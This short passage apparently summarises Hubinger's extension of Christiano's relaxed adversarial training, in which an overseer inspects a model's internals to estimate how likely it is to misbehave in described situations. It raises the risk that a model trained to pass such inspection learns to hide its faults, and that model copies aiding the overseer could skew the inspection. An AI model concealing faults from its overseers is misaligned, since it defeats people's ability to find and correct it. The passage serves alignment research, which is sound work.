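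Hubinger builds on Christiano's proposal to let the searcher describe a situation instead of constructing it. An overseer then examines the model's internals and estimates how likely it is to misbehave in such a situation, and training penalises the model accordingly. The overseer is a human working with copies of the model, so the model's faults could affect the inspection. Using an earlier version that the developer already trusts would reduce that risk. Hubinger adds that a model trained to pass inspection may learn to hide its faults instead of losing them. If a rare question could lead the system to take an irreversible step, a developer who has found no failures would still be wise to have a person approve that step first.
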